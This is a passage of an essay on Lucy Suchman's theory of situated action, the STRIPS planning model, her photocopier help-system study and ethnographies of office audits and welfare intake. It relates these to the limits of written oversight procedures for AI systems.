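# Situated action, the limits of plans, and the reach of formal oversight procedures

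## Plans, procedures and the idea of situated action

Situated action is a social science term for action that develops in response to the particular circumstances in which it occurs. The American anthropologist Lucy Suchman popularized the term in the 1980s. Most artificial intelligence researchers at the time held that a person acts by forming a plan and then carrying it out. Suchman held that people use plans as one resource among others, and that what they do depends heavily on the circumstances they encounter. The disagreement raises the question, for anyone who writes rules for other people, of whether a rule written in advance can govern circumstances its author has not seen.

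Governments and AI companies now write many such rules. A plan, in the sense used here, is a description, made in advance, of the steps or conditions for reaching a goal, and a procedure is a plan that an organisation has written down and expects people to follow. A formal oversight procedure is a written rule for checking an AI system. It can apply at three moments:

- Before release, a developer or an outside evaluator tests the system, and the rule fixes which results should hold the release back.
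- During use, a person with the authority to intervene (an overseer) monitors what the system does.
- Afterwards, someone reads the logs or investigates an incident and decides what has to change.

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act make some of these checks compulsory. People mostly draft the checks before they know who will use a system, for which tasks, with what other software attached and under how much time pressure. Even a review after the fact tends to follow a form with headings chosen in advance.

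In her early work, Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier and clerks process paperwork. She did not study AI oversight, so anything her findings imply about checking AI systems needs separate evidence.

### An anthropologist at Xerox

Suchman took her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984 and worked for 22 years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) before moving to Lancaster University in England. Xerox issued her thesis as a technical report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which is the version followed here. Cambridge University Press published the book two years later.

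A copier company had a fairly simple reason to want an anthropologist. According to Suchman, designers' machines were growing more complex while everyone expected users to need less training. One hoped-for solution was a machine that would explain itself, fitting its explanations to the user as a good coach fits advice to a pupil. Whether a machine can do that depends on how people make sense of one another's words and actions. Social scientists had studied this closely, but their results had barely reached the people who built interactive machines. John Seely Brown, who managed PARC's Intelligent Systems Laboratory, gave Suchman time, money and the freedom to pursue her research as she chose.

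She chose a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Her PARC colleague Richard Fikes had designed the help system, and he had earlier helped to write the program that is the clearest example of the planning model.

### The planning model

That program was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It made plans for Shakey, a robot that moved through several rooms and pushed boxes. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) give the planner a model of the world, a goal and a set of operators. The model is a list of logical statements about where the robot and the objects are. The goal is a statement that should be true at the end. Each operator represents something the robot can do. It has preconditions, which must hold before it applies, and effects, which are a list of statements to delete from the model and a list of statements to add to it.

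Suppose the robot is at place *a*, a box is at place *c*, and the goal is to have the box at place *b*. Two operators are enough to reach the goal.

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(*a*, *c*) | robot at *a* | robot at *a* | robot at *c* |
| push(box, *c*, *b*) | robot at *c*, box at *c* | robot at *c*, box at *c* | robot at *b*, box at *b* |

The search begins by comparing the model with the goal. The box is not at *b*, and the operator "push" would put it there. But "push" requires the robot to be at *c*, and the robot is at *a*, so reaching *c* becomes a subgoal. The operator "goto" achieves it, and its precondition already holds. The finished plan is goto(*a*, *c*) followed by push(box, *c*, *b*). Nothing in the room has moved yet. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish operators, which alter the model during planning, from the routines that later make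 the robot act.

STRIPS also assumes that any fact on neither of an operator's lists stays true when the operator is applied. Moving a robot changes very little in a room, yet an earlier system, by Cordell Green, needed special axioms to establish after every move that each box was still in its place. Nilsson and Fikes adopted their assumption to avoid that work. It is a sensible simplification, but it is reliable only if nothing except the robot changes the room. If a visitor moves the box after the planner has finished, the box is still at *c* in the model, and the robot will go to *c* and try to push a box that is no longer there.

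The engineers knew this, and a companion program called PLANEX monitored execution. On Suchman's account, though, it monitored the execution of the plan and not the robot's movements. PLANEX treated each step executed in the program as one the robot had physically taken, added a margin of error for each move, and triggered a camera reading of the robot's position only once the accumulated error was large. Earl Sacerdoti's later system NOAH, built at the same institute, replaced the robot with a human apprentice. It issued an instruction and then prompted the apprentice to say whether he had finished. A "yes" counted as evidence that he had both understood the instruction and carried it out.

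Twenty years after the first STRIPS note, *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) still defined a planning problem by an initial state, a goal, and operators with preconditions and effects. Fikes and Nilsson, who wrote STRIPS, later recalled that planning research had kept to that formulation for many years and had often borrowed the STRIPS representation.

An anthropologist need not object to this scheme as a way to run a robot, but Suchman opposed it as a theory of people. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had proposed such a theory in 1960. They defined a plan as a process in the organism that controls the order of its operations, and compared it to a computer program. On this view, the plan comes first and produces the action, so understanding what someone is doing means working out which plan they are executing.

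Suchman argues that a plan stated in advance is necessarily vague, because it must leave room for whatever turns up. An account given afterwards leaves out the improvising and makes the action look as if it had followed the plan all along. Her opening example, taken from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, compares two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that the European navigator, too, is responding to conditions as they arise, although the chart makes this easy to miss.

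### Ethnomethodology, indexicality and repair

Suchman drew on ethnomethodology to explain how people manage without a controlling plan. Ethnomethodology, founded by Harold Garfinkel of the University of California, Los Angeles, is the sociological study of the methods people use to make their actions orderly and understandable to one another. Earlier sociologists had mostly explained orderly conduct by norms that people absorb from their society and then obey. Garfinkel wanted to know how people produce that order in the moment, and one of his techniques was to disrupt it.

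For *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Garfinkel had students ask a friend or acquaintance to clarify an ordinary remark, without letting on that anything unusual was happening. When a woman in a car pool mentioned that she had had a flat tire on the way to work, the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then replied with hostility that a flat tire is a flat tire. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such encounters, and the ones Garfinkel prints as typical mostly end in irritation or worse. He concludes that people require vagueness in everyday talk and treat a demand for precision as a kind of offence. The evidence is informal, since the students were reporting on their own pranks and Garfinkel picked the excerpts. It shows that people expect vague remarks to be accepted and that this expectation can be strong, but it gives little indication of how far the expectation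 extends.

The vagueness works because of indexicality, the dependence of an expression's meaning on the occasion of its use. "Here" and "now" are the standard examples, but ethnomethodologists apply the idea to all language. One of Garfinkel's students wrote down a conversation in which he told his wife that Dana had "succeeded in putting a penny in a parking meter today without being picked up". A stranger who knows every word still doesn't know that Dana is their four-year-old son, that someone had always had to lift him before, or that father and son were on their way home from nursery school. The student's wife knew enough to fill in all of this, and she also inferred from the meter that they had stopped somewhere.

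The wife guessed the record store, and her husband corrected her. He had taken the boy to the shoe repair shop, and had been to the record store earlier, before he collected him. This correction is an example of repair, the work of noticing and correcting a misunderstanding or other trouble while an activity is under way. People can speak vaguely in large part because repair often takes only a short reply like his. Suchman cites two computer scientists, Philip Hayes and Raj Reddy, who observed in 1983 that people clear up a failure of understanding with a brief exchange and resume where they left off, while the computer systems of the day could not do this and were liable to break down completely. Repair also helps to explain the fury over the flat tire, where the student asked for a repair although nothing had been misunderstood.

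### Why no instruction can state everything

A natural response is to write more down, which Garfinkel tried with his students. He asked them to write what the parties to a conversation had said on the left of a page and what the parties had understood on the right. He kept asking for more accuracy. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible.

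In Suchman's reading, the students failed not because the list was too long but because every sentence they added on the right also depended on its occasion, and so created something further to explain. If the husband adds that he parked in a metered zone, he relies on a reader who knows that drivers pay to park and that the slot is too high for a small child to reach. Explaining those facts would rely on still other background knowledge. The students were creating the background as they wrote, rather than copying out something that already existed in full.

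Instructions are also incomplete. Suchman borrows a case from the linguist John Gumperz, in which a secretary asks a colleague whether she will be around for the next ten minutes, and the colleague tells the secretary to take her break. A rule for this exchange might say that when a secretary asks near break time about a co-worker's plans for that period, the co-worker should hear it as a request to leave for a break. Gumperz points out that such a rule is too narrow to cover many situations and still not specific enough to predict the reply. The colleague didn't need the rule because she could look at the situation she was in. Anyone who follows an instruction does something similar, because every instruction ends in an unwritten "and so on" that the follower must fill in on the spot. Suchman quotes Garfinkel, who compares complaining about this improvisation to wanting a building's walls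 out of the way for a better view of what holds up the roof.

This argument gives good reason to think that no text, however long, can guarantee a single interpretation in every setting. It does not show that detailed instructions are no better than sketchy ones, or that instructions generally fail. Most recipes work because cooks fill the gaps without noticing them. STRIPS needed only two preconditions for "push" because its designers also decided what the planner's world contained. Nobody has that control over a hospital ward or a company's computer network. A written check on an AI system will also be incomplete, but it may still work. Whether it does depends largely on who fills the gaps, what that person can see at the time, and whether anyone notices a wrong guess while it can still be corrected.

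Suchman treats plans as resources that people consult and interpret as they act, while the planning tradition treats them as controls that determine what people do. Researchers who study safety at work are divided in a similar way. Some treat rules as constraints, which experts set and others must not cross, and others treat them as local know-how, which the people doing the job build up from experience and keep revising.

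## Suchman's photocopier study and the case for situated action

Suchman accepts that people plan, and claims that they use their plans as resources. In the 1985 report, she defines plans as formulations of the conditions that come before an action and the consequences that follow from it, and she treats making and citing them as an ordinary part of practical life. But she argues that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it".

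Plans stated in advance are useful partly because they are vague. Someone who says she is going to work doesn't specify her route, how she will handle traffic or what she will do if the road is closed, and she usually decides these things on the way. Plans also omit details when people use them afterwards to describe what they did. Suchman illustrates this with research by Amerine and Bilmes, who watched third-grade children carry out science experiments from instructions. The children used two identical pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the class decided that the second pan was luckier. Children began to compete for it, and eventually nobody used the other one. When such an experiment succeeds, the written instructions can also serve as a report of what the children did, with the lucky pan left out as irrelevant.

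While someone is acting, a plan works rather like a map. A mapmaker leaves out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of him. The map helps only if he can match it to what he sees, and nobody can learn how he does this from the map alone. Planning researchers instead treated the plan as a strict model of the action, with each goal and subgoal corresponding to a part of it. If a plan is only a map, saying that someone acted according to plan doesn't explain how she did it. Suchman saw explaining this as the outstanding problem for a science of action.

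Suchman's report opens with two navigators, one European and one from Truk. She writes that situated action is essentially Trukese "however planned or unplanned", which includes the European and his chart. The comparison can obscure this, and a quick reader might conclude that Europeans plan, sailors from Truk improvise, and Suchman prefers improvising. Her wording is partly responsible, since she writes that the European navigator "embodies" the scientific model of purposeful action, and in the passage she quotes, he alters his plan before he responds to anything unexpected.

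In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the enlarged 2007 edition, Suchman left the original text almost unchanged but added footnotes on wording that had caused problems she had not foreseen. She also restated her core argument that a written prescription presupposes, but cannot fully specify, actions that depend on circumstances. This version is easier to defend than the contrast between navigators because it makes no claim about anyone's mental processes and the photocopier evidence bears on it directly.

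### From a complaint to a set of videotapes

The study began when a group of Xerox's customer service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to PARC to ask for help with a large new copier that buyers were calling "too complicated". Xerox had advertised the machine with a figure in a scientist's white coat assuring readers that they only had to press a green button.

The designers found the complaint puzzling, because even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users, who at that stage had only written instructions. The users were visibly confused, but she could not work out what was going wrong as it happened, and she concluded that she needed a video record she could replay.

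Suchman then persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at PARC and invite co-workers to try it. The co-workers were scientists and engineers, much like the figure in the advertisement, and they had trouble too. Suchman inferred that users struggled because the machine was unfamiliar, not because they lacked general technical sophistication. Making sense of an unfamiliar object takes work that better instructions cannot entirely remove.

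Meanwhile, her colleagues were building the computerised help system. The 1985 report is based on a second series of videotapes, which shows people using the copier for the first time with this system attached. Some of the users were eminent computer scientists. Suchman gave the users tasks that she had already seen cause problems, then left them alone with the machine. She called this a sort of uncontrolled experimentation.

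Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs, although not all of them did. Two people who share a simple job have to tell each other what they think is happening, what they have already done and why they want to try something else, so a pair produces a running commentary without prompting from a researcher. But partners can also talk each other into or out of mistakes, and some of what they say is about working together rather than about the copying. Suchman acknowledged this and set it aside to concentrate on what passed between the users and the machine.

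She also refused to code the tapes with categories chosen in advance. Her reason comes from a story that the philosopher John Searle credits to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists are identical, but neither describes how the man shopped, such as how he found the right aisle or chose between brands. A researcher who starts with a form for recording only the result of each action will similarly miss how people carry out the activity.

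Suchman picked jobs that were known to be hard and people who had never done them, so her tapes are good evidence of the kinds of trouble that occur and how each one unfolds, but not of how often people fail with such a machine. She didn't present the study as a usability test.

### How the help system worked

The user began by answering questions on a screen about the originals and the copies she wanted, such as whether the document was bound and whether she wanted two-sided copies. Her answers filled in a job specification, a data structure with a field for each answer. The program used the specification to select a plan, which it presented to her as a series of displays, each with text and drawings.

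The designers then assumed that the user was following the instructions and that the instructions described the plan, so the user must be following the plan. On that reasoning, a change in the machine's state, such as a cover closing, showed how far through the plan she had got. The designers ended each display that called for action with a step the machine could detect, and this step brought up the next display. Following the earlier instructions on the same display might have no detectable effect. If the user got one of those wrong, the next display appeared anyway and seemed to confirm everything she had done.

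For the first stage of copying a bound document, the plan had six steps.

| Step | What happens | Condition that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine sets its control panel | Panel set |
| 2 | The user unlatches and raises the document handler | Handler raised |
| 3 | The user places the original on the glass and slides the document cover over it | Cover closed |
| 4 | The machine gets ready | Machine ready |
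| 5 | The user presses Start | Printing under way |
| 6 | The machine finishes printing | Copy made |

After every change of state, the program went to step 6 and worked backwards rather than running through the steps in order. Step 6 required printing to be under way. If it was not, the program moved to step 5, which required a set panel, a raised handler, a closed cover and a ready machine. Each requirement had a pointer to the step that would satisfy it. If the handler was down, the program went to step 2 and displayed the instructions for raising it. Once the user had raised it, the program checked again from step 6 and, if the cover was still open, displayed the instructions in step 3.

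STRIPS also worked backwards, but to construct a plan. The help system already had a plan and worked backwards to find the user's place in it. The program needed no memory of what the user had done, and it never told her to raise a handler that was already up. It responded the same way however the machine had reached its current state. But the sensors registered the cover and not the paper beneath it, so the program treated a closed cover over an empty glass the same as a closed cover over a page.

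### The four-column transcript

Suchman needed a way to set what the users understood beside what the machine could register, and she arrived at a transcript with four columns:

- The first column holds what the users did that the machine could not detect, including talking, reading aloud, pointing and looking round for a part.
- The second holds the few actions that changed the machine's state, such as raising the handler or selecting Start.
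- The third holds what the machine made available to the users, mainly its displays and the copies it delivered.
- The fourth holds the designers' rationale for each response.

The users and the machine shared only the two middle columns. The users could not see the rationale, and the machine had no access to the conversation. Reading across a row shows whether the users and the designers interpreted the same event the same way. Suchman got most of her own understanding from the first column, because she could hear people discuss what they were trying to do. The program had to infer this from a handful of state changes, and she compared its position to watching the users through a keyhole.

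An early passage shows how much the missing column matters. A user struggles with the latch on the document handler while her partner reads out the instruction to lift up and to the left. The partner watches her, repeats the phrase, shortens it and repeats it again, until the user looks at the picture and realises that the whole unit moves. A moment later the partner notices a pause and offers to read the next instruction again. Suchman remarks that the partner is completing what the designers had attempted. The partner fits the machine's text to the trouble the user is having at that moment.

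Suchman reports similar findings from an earlier study by Burke (1982), in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, they started with a minimal description and watched the learner to see whether it was enough. On audiotape, they over-explained, apparently to prevent every possible difficulty. The instructor's ability to respond to the learner mattered more than whether the instruction was spoken or written. The help system's designers wanted some of that responsiveness in a product that a company could ship to any office.

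### One check, two results

The backward check could make the machine seem responsive. One pair had placed a page of a bound document on the glass, closed the cover and started the job before discovering that the original was larger than standard paper. They returned to the job specification, selected a reduction and told the machine to proceed. One of them predicted that a Start button would soon appear, because it had done so the last time. The button did appear, but the last time the machine had first shown two displays of instructions. This time the program skipped both because the handler was already up and the cover already closed. The users did not notice the difference, and Suchman takes this as a sign of success, because people expect one another to adjust in this way and rarely remark on it.

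Later the check failed for the same pair. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so anyone with a bound document first had to make a loose master copy on the glass. The pair made their master and then the two-sided copies, but found the pages in the wrong order. They decided to repeat the job and left the specification unchanged because they still thought of it as copying a bound document. The program then returned them to the instructions for putting a bound document on the glass.

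The users expected the machine to move on once it "realizes that we've done all that". After eight seconds, they opened the job specification, decided nothing in it needed changing and went back to the same display. Then one of them raised and lowered the handler, hoping the machine would "think we're done". The screen changed briefly, then changed back. Suchman points out in a footnote that the idea was sound, since the program would have gone on if they had opened and closed the small document cover instead. Eventually they worked out that the specification still described the document as bound, changed the answer to "no" and got a new plan.

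In both episodes the program checked the machine's present state and ignored the history. This made no difference the first time, but the second time only the history distinguished starting the job from resuming it, and no sensor could register it. Suchman concludes that insensitivity to particular circumstances is both the design's central resource and its fundamental limitation. The program could serve any user in any office because it did not depend on who she was or what had happened to her so far, but for the same reason it could not help her when the problem lay in what had already happened.

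A log and better sensors would probably have solved this particular problem, since a program that recorded the finished master copy could have offered to skip the first stage. Suchman said that she was not criticising the particular design. She argues that every such improvement depends on someone having foreseen which feature of the situation would matter. The designers had already tried to cover the likely questions by giving each instruction a diagram and a further explanation of how, where or why. This often worked. On one tape, the screen changed to a picture of a part just as a user was asking where it was. The change looked like an answer, but the program was only following its own timing. On other tapes, the display explained something other than what the users wanted to know.

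We cannot tell from the tapes how far better engineering can push back this limit. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who defended symbolic models of thought, later argued that such models could accommodate situated action. The copier does show that adding a sensor lets the program detect one more circumstance, but someone must still decide in advance what that circumstance will mean.

### How users read the machine's replies

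The users did a lot to keep the exchange going, but they relied on habits from conversation, which sometimes made matters worse. They took a new instruction as confirmation that their last action had been right. If nothing happened, they assumed they had left something unfinished. If the same instruction came back, they thought they should repeat the step or that they had done it wrong.

People can find meaning in meaningless replies. Suchman recalls an experiment in which Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random. The students nonetheless found consistent advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. The copier's displays were far from random, but users interpreted them just as charitably.

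Several pairs misunderstood an instruction to slide the document cover to the left until it latched. The cover was a small part inside the raised handler, but they took the whole handler for the cover and pushed it down. This undid the previous step, so the backward check found the handler lowered and brought back the instructions for raising it. One pair initially read these as the next step. One of them objected that she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down", but the pair gave the new display more weight than the mismatch.

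Another pair stayed in this loop for much longer. They had hesitated over which part was the cover, but the extra help on the display explained only that the cover was there to shield the user's eyes, not which part it was. They pushed down the handler. When the instructions for raising it came back, they went through them, agreed that they had done everything and decided that the machine must be about to start by itself. When it did not start, they reread a phrase saying that raising the handler would allow them to place the document on the glass. They concluded that the machine was telling them they had placed it badly, although it could not detect how the document lay. After several more attempts, one of them stopped at the word "slide", looked again and found the cover.

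Suchman observes that this kind of loop does not arise between people. Someone who sees that a listener has misunderstood rarely repeats an instruction word for word. She rephrases it or points, and the listener takes any repetition as a hint that something went wrong. The program repeated an instruction because the machine had returned to an earlier state, and it could not show whether the instruction meant "do this next" or "you have just undone this". Users had to work out which, usually by performing the action again and noticing something they had missed.

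### The false alarm

Suchman names two further kinds of trouble. In a false alarm, the user's misconception makes her see an error where there is none. In a garden path, her misconception leads her to make an actual error, and the machine's response hides it.

In her example of a false alarm, a pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. As before, they first had to make one loose master copy on the glass, page by page, and then feed the master through the handler to produce the five sets. The pair did not know this. They correctly put the first page on the glass, closed the cover and pressed Start, and the machine delivered one copy, as it should have.

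One of the users looked at the output and said that they were supposed to have five copies. The display instructed them to slide back the cover and remove the original, which was the proper next step, but they now wanted to know what had gone wrong. When one of them asked what they should do, she was asking how to fix the problem. They paused for a long time to study the screen. The machine's state recorded only that it had made a copy and was ready for another page, so it gave no sign that the users believed the job had failed.

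Later on the same tape, they had finished the master and expected the machine to produce the remaining four copies automatically. They waited eleven seconds and nothing came out. They still had to lower the handler until it latched, which would have started the second stage. Because they thought their part was over, this instruction looked like clearing up, which Suchman compares to putting away the bowls after baking a cake. They took the lack of output to mean that they had to repeat the procedure, and concluded that they would have to go through it five times. They had made no mistakes so far, but the false alarm was about to lead them into one.

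People normally judge an action's success by comparing its result with the one they expect. This works badly for a procedure in stages, because a correct intermediate result can look like a failed final one, and only someone who knows the stages can tell them apart. Suchman finds a parallel in Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel's research on medical interviews. Doctors complained that patients concealed important symptoms until the end of a visit. Beckman and Frankel found that the doctors began testing hypotheses at the first symptom mentioned, which left patients little chance to bring up the rest. The patients had concealed nothing, but they didn't know the plan of the interview and could only respond to whatever the doctor did next. Similarly, a plan governed the copier's behaviour, but users had to piece it together from the displays.

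### The garden path

In the garden path example, the users wanted four one-sided copies of a document whose pages were already loose. The right procedure was to load all the pages into the handler at once, but one user assumed the machine copied one page at a time. The table follows Suchman's four columns.

| What the machine could not detect | What it could detect | What the users saw | The designers' rationale |
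|---|---|---|---|
| The user assumes that pages go in singly | She puts page one in the handler | An instruction to press Start | A document is in the handler, so the machine is ready to print |
| She looks for the button, and her partner finds it on the screen | She selects Start | Four copies of page one, then an instruction to remove the original | The job is complete |
| She remarks that the machine has made four of the first page | She takes page one out | An instruction to remove the copies | The original is out, so the copies come next |
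| She holds page two over the handler and asks whether the screen says to put it in yet | She puts page two in | An instruction to remove the original | A document is still in the handler after a completed job |

The mistake is in the first row. The machine could detect that the handler held a document but not that most of the pages were missing, so one sheet satisfied the check. The instruction to press Start then implied that the user had loaded the document correctly. The output didn't reveal the mistake either, because she wanted four copies of each page and got four good copies of page one.

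The last row shows how she took a sign of trouble as confirmation that she was doing well. As far as the program could detect, putting in page two recreated the situation from before she took out page one, with a finished job and a document left in the handler, so the display asked her to remove the document. Taken literally, the instruction was to undo what she had just done. But she said that she had moved the original and put in the second page, as if "remove" meant making room for the next sheet.

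Some of the best support for this reading comes from researchers on the other side of the argument. Suchman describes experiments from 1978 in which Schmidt and colleagues studied how people work out what someone else is trying to do. Subjects settled early on one hypothesis about the other person's plan, and when an action did not fit, they explained it away if they could before reconsidering the plan. Schmidt and colleagues took this as evidence that understanding an action consists of recognising a plan. Suchman rejects that conclusion, but the user at the copier explains away the machine's behaviour in the same way.

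A user having a false alarm at least knows that something seems wrong. The pair who wanted five copies said they were in difficulty, and anyone nearby could have corrected them in a sentence. A user on a garden path doesn't notice a problem, so she has no reason to ask for help. The machine worked correctly in both cases, and every sensor reading was accurate. To catch the mistake, somebody would have had to know both what the user meant to do and what the check was measuring, and neither the user nor the program had both pieces of information.

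### A recreation thirty years later

In 2014 John Rooksby recreated the photocopier study with nine pairs of people and an ordinary copier. A study this small cannot measure how common a problem is. If a misunderstanding affects one pair in ten, there is about a 39 per cent chance that none of the nine pairs will have it. Even if all nine pairs had the same misunderstanding, the true rate could still be as low as about 72 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. The ordinary copier also lacked the 1980s help system, so the recreation can't test Suchman's account of how that system inferred the user's place in a plan. Any difference between the two studies might come from the machine, the users or three decades of familiarity with office equipment.

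A small recreation is better suited to showing whether novices still have to work out what an instruction refers to, and how they do it with a different machine, since such questions do not depend on rates. One clear recording is enough to establish that a machine's check can pass when its user has made a mistake, and Suchman had such a recording.

Suchman's larger claim, that plans do not determine what people do, needs more evidence than the photocopier study. First-time users have little choice but to interpret the instructions as they go, because they have no practised routine to fall back on. If plans ever control action closely, they are more likely to do so among people who have carried out the same procedure hundreds of times, so the accounting clerks Suchman described in a 1983 paper are a better test.

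## How office procedures are carried out in practice

Before a company pays a supplier, someone normally checks the bill against what the company ordered and what arrived. This check, called an accounts payable audit, is an oversight procedure. Whoever writes the procedure can't know in advance which invoices staff will apply it to, and outside auditors may later read the files to see whether staff followed it. Suchman's *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) follows one such audit through a difficult case.

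Suchman made the audio recording in the summer of 1979, in an accounting office that handled invoices and controlled payments for several sites of a large corporation. She notes that accounting offices, unlike welfare offices or psychiatric clinics, have remarkably explicit standards for a complete record.

When Suchman began studying office procedures, computer scientists were trying to automate offices and wanted each procedure as a fixed series of steps. But office workers described their procedures more loosely, as a partial list of things they could do and results they wanted. Suchman set out to learn how the workers understood the procedures they carried out.

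### The official sequence

When everything went smoothly, a purchase passed through seven steps:

1. The procurement office issues a purchase order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the Accounting Office.
2. The Accounting Office puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. As the goods arrive, the receiving department marks them off on its own copy, known as the receiver, and sends a copy of that to Accounting.
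4. The supplier's invoice comes in the post, and Accounting matches it with the waiting purchase order and receiver.
5. With all three documents in hand, a clerk audits the price, quantity, sales tax, account numbers and part numbers.
6. If the audit turns up no discrepancy, work on the payment begins.
7. When the payment goes out, the clerk attaches the three documents behind a copy of the cheque and puts the bundle in the paid file.

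When a supplier delivered and billed in instalments, the clerk noted each payment in the margin of the purchase order and returned the order to the temporary file until the supplier had billed for everything. The purchase order was therefore the office's running account of what it had paid.

### The missing page

The trouble began when a past due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The office could have paid it at once, but first it had to establish that the claim was legitimate. The auditing clerk, whom Suchman calls K, searched the files with her supervisor, R. The purchase order was missing, along with any notes in its margin. The other documents gave them this picture:

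| Items | Received? | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Invoice in the paid file |
| 8 | Yes | Invoice in the paid file |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Yes | None |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | None (the past due invoice) |

The supplier had told K that the past due invoice was the last one. If so, the office must already have paid for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and K and R agreed that there had to be a record of another payment. R went through the folder of past payments to the supplier while K reread the documents they had already pulled out. She remembered the supplier saying that a number on the past due invoice made it the third bill on this order. She counted one invoice for item 3, one for item 8 and the one that had just come, so there might be no other bill to find.

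Then K noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page, and that the first page was missing. The sheet listed three of item 8 at $156, but the tax was $117. Even if each had cost $156, the goods would have come to only $468, and $117 would be a sales tax of 25 per cent. At a more plausible rate of, say, 6.5 per cent, $117 is the tax on $1,800 worth of goods. The tax therefore had to cover other items, which must have been on page one.

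The packing slips attached to the invoice listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5 as well as 8, which suggested that the invoice covered all five. The office had a cheque on file for this invoice, so K concluded that the office had paid for them. Three invoices now accounted for all eight items, and the supplier was right that only 6 and 7 remained.

The fifth step of the procedure requires a clerk to check the sales tax. K also used the tax to work out what a lost page had contained, a use that no step mentions. Her inference was good but not conclusive. The tax showed that page one had listed something, and the slips made it likely that it had listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5. The amount of the cheque would have been another test, but the extracts Suchman prints don't show anyone comparing it with the invoice. R wanted the page itself, so he told K to phone the supplier and ask for it, pointing out that the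 office was about to do the supplier a favour and could expect one in return.

### What a later auditor can learn

Once K and R had established the history of the order, the office paid as though the record were complete and filled in the documents afterwards, although the official sequence puts the complete set of documents before payment. Suchman considers completing a record after the event central to record-keeping, not a lapse, because a procedure specifies the outcome staff should reach but not necessarily how they reach it. Staff assemble an orderly record from whatever happened in the particular case, and that record then serves as evidence that they followed the procedure.

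Suchman says this is not faking. K and R were trying to find out whether the corporation owed the money, and the page they requested was from a real invoice. The finished file could contain only genuine documents and still give a false impression of the order in which things happened.

Suppose the supplier sends page one and K adds it to the bundle. An auditor who opens the file a year later can add up the goods, check the tax against both pages, compare the items with the receiver and find the cheque. The file is good evidence that the corporation owed the money, but much weaker evidence that anyone completed the check before paying. The auditor may not be able to tell that the page was missing, or that a clerk worked out its contents from a tax figure.

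How the page disappeared matters too. Someone may have audited the whole invoice properly and lost a sheet later, or someone may have paid it without seeing page one, in which case the audit failed. Adding the page now would remove the clearest sign that anything had gone wrong and make the same failure harder to notice next time.

A dishonest clerk can also complete a record after the event. Suchman could tell that K and R were making an honest inquiry because she had a tape of it, but an auditor has only the file. To tell an honest record from a dishonest one, the auditor needs evidence that the staff did not assemble, such as the supplier's account of what it sent and when.

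*Plans as Situated Action* (Bardram, 1997) describes medical records that note only where staff deviated from the standard protocol for treating a patient. The reader sees the exceptions immediately, but has to assume that everything unrecorded followed the protocol.

### How a welfare office protected its check

K and R investigated until the documents made sense. Staff who have less time, or less reason to believe the person in front of them, may defend the check instead. Zimmerman (1969), in *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency*, studied an office of 263 staff in the western United States that he calls Lakeside. He divided his time between three of the eight intake units, which decided whether applicants qualified for public assistance, and closely observed three supervisors, three clerks and 14 caseworkers. He also taped some of their discussions.

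Even the simplest rules at Lakeside required judgment. Receptionists assigned applicants to caseworkers in strict order by filling in a grid, one cell after another. When following this order caused a problem, a receptionist suspended the rule and considered this a reasonable solution.

The caseworkers' main task was to turn an applicant's story into a case record. They treated applicants' statements as unproven unless the statements counted against the applicant, and they generally accepted official documents without question. The finished record showed both that the applicant met the conditions for aid and that the caseworker had investigated properly. The caseworker's own notes could serve as proof, so if she wrote that she had seen a letter confirming a pension, her note verified the applicant's income.

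One applicant, Mr A., was a mason whose client had not paid him. He applied to a programme that required unemployed parents to look for work, so he submitted a list of firms he said he had approached, and his caseworker phoned them. Two said they had no record of him and would have had one if he had applied. The caseworker thought Mr A. might have asked whether there were any jobs and left when he heard there were none. The caseworker's supervisor disagreed, saying that firms like these had a record of anyone who even came through the gate.

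She did not explain how the person answering the phone would find such a record. Zimmerman argues that the office had strong reasons to accept her version anyway. Caseworkers had thirty days to finish a case, and the office lost state and federal money on cases that took longer. If a caseworker could always reply that the applicant might have gone to another department, a phone call could never settle whether he had looked for work, so staff declined to consider how the check might fail.

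Mr A. got another chance to prove that he was looking for work, and the office eventually approved his case. Zimmerman suspected that his own presence might have helped. Another man, who had run away at 17 and changed his name, could not document his age. His caseworker believed that he was 65 but could have approved him only by falsifying the record, so the office turned him down.

An auditor would find nothing wrong with that file. In the accounts payable case, the staff probably reached the right answer, and the finished record simplified how they got there. At Lakeside, staff could follow the procedure exactly and still refuse someone who qualified. Their record would show why the decision was proper under the procedure, but not whether it was correct.

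### Work that the record has no place for

Lakeside also used its records to count work. An office's staffing depended on its number of signed applications, so supervisors discouraged caseworkers from cancelling them, which kept the reported workload as high as possible. Each entry in a record designed for counting may be accurate even if the record as a whole describes the work poorly.

Julian Orr found a clear example among Xerox's photocopier technicians, whom he describes in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Orr, an anthropologist at PARC with a technical background, took the company's three-week course on one of its copiers and then observed technicians in the field. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports that, officially, a technician needed only to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service manuals would direct everything else. Safety researchers would call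 this official account work-as-imagined, as opposed to work-as-done.

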